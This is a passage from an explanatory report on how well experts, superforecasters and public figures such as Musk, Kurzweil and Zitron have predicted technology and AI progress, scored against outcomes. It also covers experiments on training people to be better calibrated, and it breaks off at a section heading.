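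Costs fell faster than both the experts and the formulas predicted in five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector and sped up progress beyond the historical trend. So the formulas did better than the experts partly because their ranges were wide enough to include these unexpectedly fast declines.

Forecasts of solar power costs have continued to be too high. pv magazine describes a comparison of projections from 40 studies and 150 scenarios. A few had tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the steep drop that followed. The abstract of *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* attributes wind experts' revised outlook partly to the cost reductions of the previous five years, which were also much larger than experts had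 predicted in a 2015 survey.

Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas always beat experts. Their comparison covered ten years at most, and they point out in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that some of the experts' forecasts did include the actual cost. A formula also needs past cost data, which don't exist for a technology nobody has built yet. For such technologies, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends a method by Sievert and colleagues. Experts judge how complex a design is and how much each unit must be customised, and the forecast is based on how fast costs have fallen for similar technologies. When Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges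 overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A tournament in 2022 found that forecasts of clean energy can also be too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 people from June to October. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, most of them about long-run dangers to humanity, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's mind much in four months of discussion.

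By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had been badly surprised by AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
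| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people erred in the other direction on green technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

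The hydrogen result contrasts with Meng and colleagues' study, in which at least one of two kinds of electrolyser had become cheaper by 2019 than forecasts suggested. But hydrogen itself cost much more in 2024 than forecasters expected. A cheaper component evidently doesn't guarantee a cheap product, so an investor can't correct energy forecasts by always assuming that progress will be faster, or always slower, than predicted.

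Superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them more wrong about AI and less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A group of educated laypeople did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

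Individual participants, expert or not, did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favors such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Averaging, one of several ways to correct a forecast, improved accuracy more than expertise did.

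### Forecasts of AI progress

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he repeated the exercise for 2023. The forecasters underestimated progress both times. Steinhardt wrote that true performance had landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes him. That review reports that Steinhardt's own predictions and those on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while the hired superforecasters missed by the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

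*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a mid-2022 AI Impacts survey in which machine learning experts expected that AI would need years before it could write a high school history essay. ChatGPT came out a few months later and could write one.

That forecast was clearly too slow, but this doesn't by itself show overconfidence. A researcher who in 2022 gave even odds of success by 2027 might still have given a 10% chance to success in the next year, in which case the early success was an ordinary surprise. If she gave that year 0.1%, the early success is strong evidence that she was too sure. The tournament is more informative because participants gave a probability for each result.

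The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters new questions every month. Panel members have to give numbers that can be scored, whereas company leaders seldom give odds when they predict AI progress in public. Most of the forecasts can't be scored yet. One of the earliest misses was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on its November and December 2025 survey, says the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

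That miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Each additional problem solved adds nearly 7 points, so scores will rise in large jumps. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. Superforecasters also disagreed more than the median shows, and the most optimistic quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

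A survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress to the public, had better results. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers. AI Digest recruited the respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group expected much faster AI progress than most people do. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the actual results.

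| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
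| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the actual result, close to the 80% the forecasters claimed and far better than the finance chiefs' 31.5%. People can evidently give reasonable ranges, at least when they care enough about a topic to fill in an optional box. The task may also have been easier because benchmark scores have a maximum and these forecasters had a recent score to start from.

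Their ranges did worst on revenue, which has no maximum. The survey had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, while the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many of those who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The old starting figure accounts for only part of the error, because tripling the correct one gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

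Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, and the forecast on weapons caused most of the error. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

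### Questions that share a cause

The four AI questions that the superforecasters answered weren't independent, since they all depended on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the forecasts as if the questions were independent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen. If a single burst of progress would make all four happen together, the chance is that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The chance implied by the forecasts is somewhere between these two figures, but nobody knows where. The forecasters were too sure that AI would progress slowly, but they may have made one large mistake rather than four.

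Statisticians have a rough formula for how much information related questions contain:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors on the tournament's 38 questions had a correlation of just 0.2, the questions would provide about as much information as four or five independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, and it was probably higher among the AI questions than between the AI questions and the nuclear weapons questions.

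Adding people to a survey doesn't add independent outcomes when they all forecast the same return. Boutros and colleagues report that all 280 finance chiefs surveyed in early 2008 gave ranges that missed the actual return, but those misses came from one event, the financial crisis, which then sent the market down by 47%. The 14,800 forecasts cover only about 17 separate years of returns. The evidence that the finance chiefs were overconfident is still strong, because their ranges were also only about a third as wide as the spread of annual returns since 1950, which they could have looked up.

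Meng and colleagues have no such second check. Their six technologies all belong to one sector and benefited from the same policies over the same decade, so the finding that costs fall faster than forecast may reflect conditions in the 2010s more than a general pattern in technology. The good result for the 2025 AI forecasters is just as fragile, because the 906 ranges cover seven outcomes in a single year. If Cybench scores had been a little lower and revenue had only tripled, the same ranges would have looked underconfident.

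The next large batch of questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. So far, the institute has found that participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100, so short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

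## Public technology predictions scored after the fact

Unlike the people in those surveys, who gave a probability or a range, founders, futurists and pundits usually say only that something will happen, sometimes with a date. To score these predictions, a researcher has to collect old claims, check how many came true on time, and compare that share with the confidence the wording implied. The choices made at each step can change the result a great deal.

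### Counting without a probability

The hit rate of public technology predictions depends most on which predictions are scored. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises* collects only failures, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger lists what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of the 11 predictions had an outcome, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included a claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The loudest claims are often the boldest, so the 20% hit rate probably understates how often people are right about AI.

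Scorers also have to decide how much credit to give a prediction that comes true late. *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), from the satirical site MuskOmeter, lists 73 predictions by Elon Musk with known outcomes. Eight came true on time, 14 came true late, five came true in part and 46 failed. The site gives half credit for a late success and reports 24% accuracy. Counting only the eight that came true on time would give 11%, and adding the 14 late ones at full credit would give 30%.

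Some claims have no clear deadline. In 2012 Musk said that China's property crisis would "explode" and that the Chinese "can't hide it for much longer". Large Chinese developers began to default in 2021, so whether he was right depends on whether "much longer" can cover nine years. A claim without even a vague deadline can never fail, because it could still come true. Scorers who include such claims can record only successes from them.

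Easy claims can also inflate a score. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. compare forecasting to archery, where hitting 16% of shots is poor at close range but could be superb against distant moving targets. They therefore left out trivial predictions and ones that Musk could easily make come true, such as that Tesla would make an announcement on Thursday. Of the 43 predictions that remained, 7 (16%) came true on time. Adding 43 trivial predictions that came true would have raised his hit rate to 58%, though he would have been no better at forecasting.

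The difficulty of predictions affects how skilled a forecaster looks, but it doesn't excuse poor calibration. A forecaster can still be well calibrated on very hard predictions by giving them low probabilities.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

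1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Luke Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the results for Open Philanthropy. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

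Under the averaging rule, a forecast can fail even if most judges think it came true. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A "Bingo" from another judge would make it pass, but that rating also rewards surprise, so the scale mixes how hard a prediction was with whether it happened. The judges disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

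Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each forecast. They wrote that a responsible expert could argue for the "great likelihood" of every item, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have meant that about that many had a great likelihood of arriving, which Muehlhauser puts at perhaps 65% to 90% each.

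Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener go on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the 100 forecasts on the main list should all have probabilities above 83%.

The 100 forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.45 if each is read as a 90% probability, 0.39 at 83%, and 0.29 at 65%. Assigning 50% to every forecast would have scored better, at 0.25, so Kahn and Wiener look overconfident on every reading, although how overconfident depends on which reading is right. Muehlhauser thinks that, on his preferred reading, they did substantially worse than untrained people usually do on general-knowledge questions.

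Nobody can tell whether 45% shows any skill, because there is no base rate to compare it with. No one asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations.

### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked the past predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he used to avoid picking the names himself. All of them did badly. He put the accuracy of the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. The predictions of several others were too vague, too few or too far in the future to score.

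Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure in an article, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu scored the Wikipedia list of predictions that the article cited and found an accuracy of 7%.

Leniency about dates explains little of this gap, because removing the 12 late predictions only lowers Kurzweil's figure to 78%. The rest comes from how generously a scorer reads a prediction and what happened. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up". For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, which would make remaining life expectancy unlimited. The real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016,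 Kurzweil expected the change by 2029.

Luu says in a later essay that he also made mistakes, because long stretches of bad reasoning left him careless. But he published his grading, so readers can check each item. Albright's eight independent judges were a better safeguard than a futurist scoring himself or one sceptical reader.

For comparison, Luu reviewed people he remembered as good forecasters. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%. Luu thinks the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors. This is plausible, but he chose them because they had done well, so they can't show how often deep knowledge leads to good forecasts. Caplan's predictions were also very conservative, mostly bets against other people's bad ones, so his score doesn't mean he is twice as good a forecaster as Yegge.

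### Elon Musk's dates

Greenberg and M. published their study of Musk's predictions in April 2025 on Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. They searched his posts for words such as "predict" and "will", looked through news stories and interviews, and used an AI research tool to look for more predictions. They kept predictions with a stated or implied deadline that had already passed. They also published a preliminary version and asked readers for missing predictions, which led to a few changes but didn't alter the results much.

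Of the 43 predictions, 7 came true on time: 2 of 17 about Tesla or cars, 2 of 10 about SpaceX, 2 of 6 about society and 1 of 2 about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. None of the eight predictions on other subjects came true on time.

A hit rate of 16% would not be a failure of calibration if Musk had presented the dates as long shots. In 2024, however, he wrote that he generally aims for the date with a 50% chance, so that half his predictions should come late and half early. If he had done this, about half of the 43 should have come true on time:

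$$43 \times 0.5 = 21.5, \qquad \sqrt{43 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.28, \qquad \frac{21.5 - 7}{3.28} \approx 4.4$$

The second figure is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which luck would move the total. Musk fell short by 14.5 predictions, or 4.4 standard deviations. If the predictions were independent, a forecaster whose dates each had a 50% chance of being met would do this badly about once in 220,000 tries.

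The outcomes are not independent, though. One delay in Tesla's self-driving software could make several predictions fail, and a habit of optimistic planning could affect all of them. The shortfall would be about 2.5 standard deviations if the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.05, but only 1.4 with a correlation of 0.2, which could easily be chance. Nobody knows the real correlation. The record is still good evidence that Musk's dates are too early, but much weaker evidence than the simple test indicates.

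Missing successes are less likely to explain the result. Journalists may report Musk's failures more than his successes, as Greenberg and M. acknowledge. But even if the data omitted no failures, it would have to be missing 29 on-time successes for his rate to reach 50%.

The 50% figure is also generous. Musk gave it after making many of the predictions, and he sounded much surer in some of them. In 2014 he was "confident" that in less than a year a Tesla would drive from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching the controls. The table shows how his 43 predictions would have scored if he had given them all the same probability.

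| Probability assumed | Expected on time | Actually on time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 21.5 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 34.4 | 7 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 40.9 | 7 | 0.76 |

The same record can therefore score fairly well or very badly, depending on the probability that the scorer assigns to "will". Any probability well above 16% makes the record look overconfident.

Some people defend Musk's dates as marketing, or as deadlines to motivate his staff, but a scorecard can't test this. If he privately gave his dates a 16% chance, the whole gap between 50% and 16% was strategic, and if he believed the 50%, it was sincere. In either case, investors can use his usual lateness to estimate when a product will arrive, but they would need his private estimates to judge whether he is honest.

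On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Two days later, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) compared the claim with one from April 2024, when Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus argues that Musk had simply postponed the date by two years. Marcus had offered Musk a $1 million bet in 2024, which another investor then offered to raise to $10 million, according to *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus offered the $1 million bet again in 2026, and Musk did not respond either time.

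Musk hedged his 2024 prediction with "my guess" and "probably", but in 2026 he wrote "will". The newer claim covers only digital work, though it requires AI to be superhuman at all of it. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September he gave the end of 2027 or 2028 as the date for AI to outperform humans in every field. The extra year makes a large difference when scoring the prediction.

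Marcus thinks the prediction will fail because AI systems still make things up and can't match the best human writers. He also says Musk's errors always favour his share price. The errors do run in that direction, but an optimist who believed every date would make the same ones, so they are weak evidence that Musk doubts his own predictions. His ignoring the bet is also weak evidence, because $1 million is a trivial sum to him.

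### Too early and too late about AI

Musk is not typical of AI forecasters. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. AI company leaders were only slightly too early, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Most other people underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

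Todd also scores his own forecast. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, which was more than most panel members expected. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

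Epoch AI judged the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey to be mostly about right for 2025, so not every group underestimated the pace of progress.

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders seems to contradict the AI Forecast Ledger, where four of five settled claims failed. Part of the difference is that counting hits and misses is a bad way to compare forecasters who name early dates with those who name late ones. Suppose a company leader says that a system will arrive within six months, a professor says within ten years, and it arrives after one year. The leader's claim counts as a miss and the professor's as a hit, although the leader was wrong by six months and the professor may have been wrong by nine years. The count measures only whether the system arrived by the stated date, so a forecaster can improve her score by naming a later one.

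Lifland and Kokotajlo avoid this by measuring speed. They helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress with many specific figures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compare how fast each measure moved with its pace in the scenario. A score that takes 16 months to make the gain predicted for 12 months is moving at 75% of the predicted pace. They found an overall pace of about 65% in February 2026, and a preliminary update in July put it nearer 75%.

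The result also depends on the averaging method. The February estimate averaged results within categories first, while averaging the individual predictions directly would have given 75%. An overall pace also hides errors in opposite directions. For example, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion.

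The choice of outcome to measure can matter even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their AI systems can finish in real work inside the companies with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the *AI 2027* scenario's forecasts were more than 100 times too long for both. Todd's evidence is mostly about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where progress beat most forecasts. A company leader who promised that AI would soon do a month of ordinary office work unaided may have been much further off than one who promised a benchmark score.

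Forecasters can revise too slowly even when they know about this error. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that her mid-January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### Ed Zitron and confident dismissal

Pessimistic predictions that name a date can be scored in the same way as Musk's. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, has become one of the most widely cited critics of AI through his newsletter and podcast. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked claims that Zitron had made since 2024 and found that nearly all those with a known outcome were wrong.

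In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2024 and again in 2025. Google's parent company grew by 15% in 2025, and Microsoft by 17%. Luu allows that "dying" has no deadline, so someone could still insist that Meta will decline, but the claim that the firms had stopped growing was false.

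Other claims were easier to check. Zitron said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had 750 million by the end of that year. He also thought that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion in 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*). Zitron said the AI bubble would burst "no later than Q2 2026". By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year.

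His claims about the technology were also wrong. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) quotes his statement from summer 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". According to the article, AI improved faster by almost every measure between 2024 and 2026 than in the two years before.

Luu takes Zitron's wording to mean at least 99.9999% confidence in several cases. A calibrated speaker would be wrong about such claims at most once in a million times, so even one error would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A more lenient scorer could treat "someone should have been fired" as exaggeration and assign 95%, but several failures in a short list would still point to overconfidence. A speaker who gives 1% to an event that happens adds 0.98 to his total before averaging, the same as if he had given 99% to an event that didn't happen.

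To avoid choosing only Zitron's worst claims, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that wasn't skewed towards right or wrong ones, then read the posts it cited. He left out claims that nobody could prove false and some that were almost certain to be true. One of the latter was Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. A Reddit user had wrongly listed it as a failure, although OpenAI did raise the money.

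Safe claims can hide a bad record. Suppose a pundit gives 100 claims a 99.9% chance each. Ninety-nine are nearly certain and come true, but the one bold claim is wrong. His average Brier score is 0.01, close to a perfect 0, even though his only interesting prediction failed. Optimists can improve their scores the same way by mixing product announcements with promises about self-driving cars.

Marcus has also dismissed a forecast that turned out well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One remark can't show that Marcus is usually overconfident, and he was right to doubt Musk's 2025 date. But the remark is a reason for scorers to check all of a critic's dated claims as well as those of the people he criticises.

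Missed deadlines don't prove that Zitron's broader worries are wrong. According to The Argument, a better case for scepticism is that OpenAI and Anthropic replace their models before earning back the cost of training them, and that their rivalry could bankrupt one or both. Luu agrees that company valuations may still fall. Zitron's defenders say he is "just early", and Kurzweil's could similarly say his predictions are only late. Neither defence helps investors who relied on the predicted dates, such as someone who sold her shares because of Zitron's 2026 deadline.

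Luu compares Zitron with Kurzweil because each keeps repeating a prediction and moving its date. The biologist Paul Ehrlich did much the same with predictions of famine. In 1968 he wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980", shortly before new crop varieties and farming methods greatly increased the country's harvests. In 2015 he said that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing then.

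Zitron now makes fewer dated predictions. He has said that attaching dates to things is not very useful, and Luu found that most of his later claims either can't be proved false or are about the future. This makes his predictions harder to score but doesn't make them better calibrated. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot in the past two years.

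Zitron's record can't show whether he believed his claims, and neither can Musk's. Some of the critics Luu quotes think Zitron misleads people on purpose, which would be strategic overconfidence. Another, the security researcher Michał Zalewski, thinks that strong opinions attract attention, which gradually makes the speaker more extreme until the opinion becomes part of his identity. This is close to self-persuasion, and it would produce the same list of failed predictions as deliberate deception.

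One of Zitron's predictions, with only a rough date, is still pending. *AI Bubble 2027*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, describes the bubble's end as a series of events that could take a year or more, and cites an investor's estimate that would put the collapse around February 2027. Musk's deadline for superhuman digital work is the end of 2027. Neither man has said exactly what would settle his claim, so a scorer would have to decide now how far valuations must fall to count as a collapse, and which digital tasks AI must do better than people.

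## Experiments on training people to be better calibrated

Elon Musk has missed dozens of his target dates and still writes that things "will" happen by the end of next year, so being wrong evidently doesn't make everyone more careful. Psychologists have tried to teach calibration by showing people how often their confident answers were right or by explaining how to estimate a probability. Some of this training improves calibration, though often only slightly, and some kinds that sound sensible don't work at all.

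### Personal feedback on calibration

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran one of the most intensive programmes, described in *Training for calibration* (1980). Participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then cut the training to three sessions and saw the same pattern.

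One training session is enough to reveal a large calibration error. If someone gives 40 answers 90% confidence and gets 30 right, she has good reason to believe she is overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 200 tries. Once she says 75% whenever she would have said 90%, she has little left to learn from a second session.

A simple correction like this may also explain why the training carried over so poorly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest gains on several related tasks and none on two others. If the next questions are easy enough that our trainee's 90% answers would have been right 90% of the time, saying 75% makes her underconfident. The benefits of this kind of training also faded with time, according to a later review in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017).

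In a 1992 experiment reported in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared different kinds of feedback. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and got feedback before each of the last three. Some learned only the outcomes. Others got feedback on their calibration, feedback on their discrimination, or a statistical breakdown of how their forecasts related to the outcomes. The calibration feedback improved people's calibration and reduced their tendency to give events probabilities that were too high.

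### An hour of training before a tournament

The Good Judgment Project tested much shorter training on many more people during the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, it randomly assigned 1,593 of the volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training.

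Each kind of training was an online module of about 45 minutes. The probability module taught people to look up how often similar things had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The scenario module taught people to consider more possible futures and to check that their probabilities for competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%.

Both modules improved accuracy, and the probability module did slightly better. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score (on the original scale from 0 to 2) for forecasts in a question's first week was 0.44 without training and 0.40 with probability training. By the last week the gap had narrowed, with scores of 0.31 and 0.29. The first-week gap was the same size in the second year. Over all four years of the tournament, trained people working alone scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones.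 That comparison includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, and training may have affected who kept answering questions.

Training improved both calibration and discrimination, with stronger statistical evidence for discrimination. This fits what the module taught, because someone who looks up how often similar governments have fallen learns about the government in question and also learns to be less sure in general.

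Moore and colleagues examined nearly 495,000 forecasts that 2,860 forecasters made on 344 questions over three years of the tournament. They measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome she thought most likely, and compared it with how often such outcomes happened.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
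| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training more than halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone. Most of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. Teams of about 15 people, who communicated only online, were more accurate and slightly less overconfident than people working alone.

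A gain of 2.3 points is small, but there wasn't much overconfidence to remove. Moore and colleagues cite a review that put typical overconfidence in laboratory studies at about 9 points. Even the untrained forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome, which earlier research had found to improve calibration, and they saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard. Because the trial measured what training adds under these good conditions, it may understate what training could do for people who have never written down a probability.

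The benefit lasted through a tournament season of about nine months, and Moore and colleagues found no sign that it faded. The project revised its training each year, so the later seasons don't show how long the benefit of one round of training lasts. The training taught general lessons that carried over to hundreds of questions on different subjects, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's programme had largely failed to achieve. But the questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and none for more than 549.

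Forecasters remained overconfident when they were nearly certain. About 8% of all forecasts gave an outcome 100%, and those came true 84% of the time. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time. Both trained and untrained forecasters became less accurate as they approached complete certainty. Early forecasts were the worst. Mellers and colleagues found that outcomes given 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open happened only about 70% of the time. A founder who says flatly that a product "will" ship in three years is making the same kind of forecast over a much longer time.

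Putting top forecasters together in teams made a larger difference than training. After the first year the project put its top 60 performers, the superforecasters, into teams of 12. In the second year they scored 0.25 in a question's first week, while trained people in ordinary teams scored 0.40. The 0.15 gap is nearly four times the gain from training people who worked alone. The project didn't leave a matching group of top performers to work alone, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from talent and how much from teamwork. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

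### Automated training

Calibration training would be easier for companies to use if software could give the feedback. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) compared people who received automated personal feedback with a group that had no training. People forecast baseball games in one experiment and whether players would go bust in a modified game of blackjack in the other. Training lowered people's confidence, but it clearly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration only in the blackjack experiment. Baseball is the more realistic task, so the weaker result there is discouraging.

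In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour and led to modestly lower overconfidence and modestly better calibration and Brier scores. The training wasn't about football, so the result suggests that some of the benefit carries over to other topics.

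Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used matching, which means sorting people into groups with similar characteristics and comparing trained with untrained people within each group. Matching can correct only for characteristics they measured. If the keener students also took the harder training more seriously, for example, the effect of their enthusiasm would look like an effect of the app.

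### Feedback that did not help

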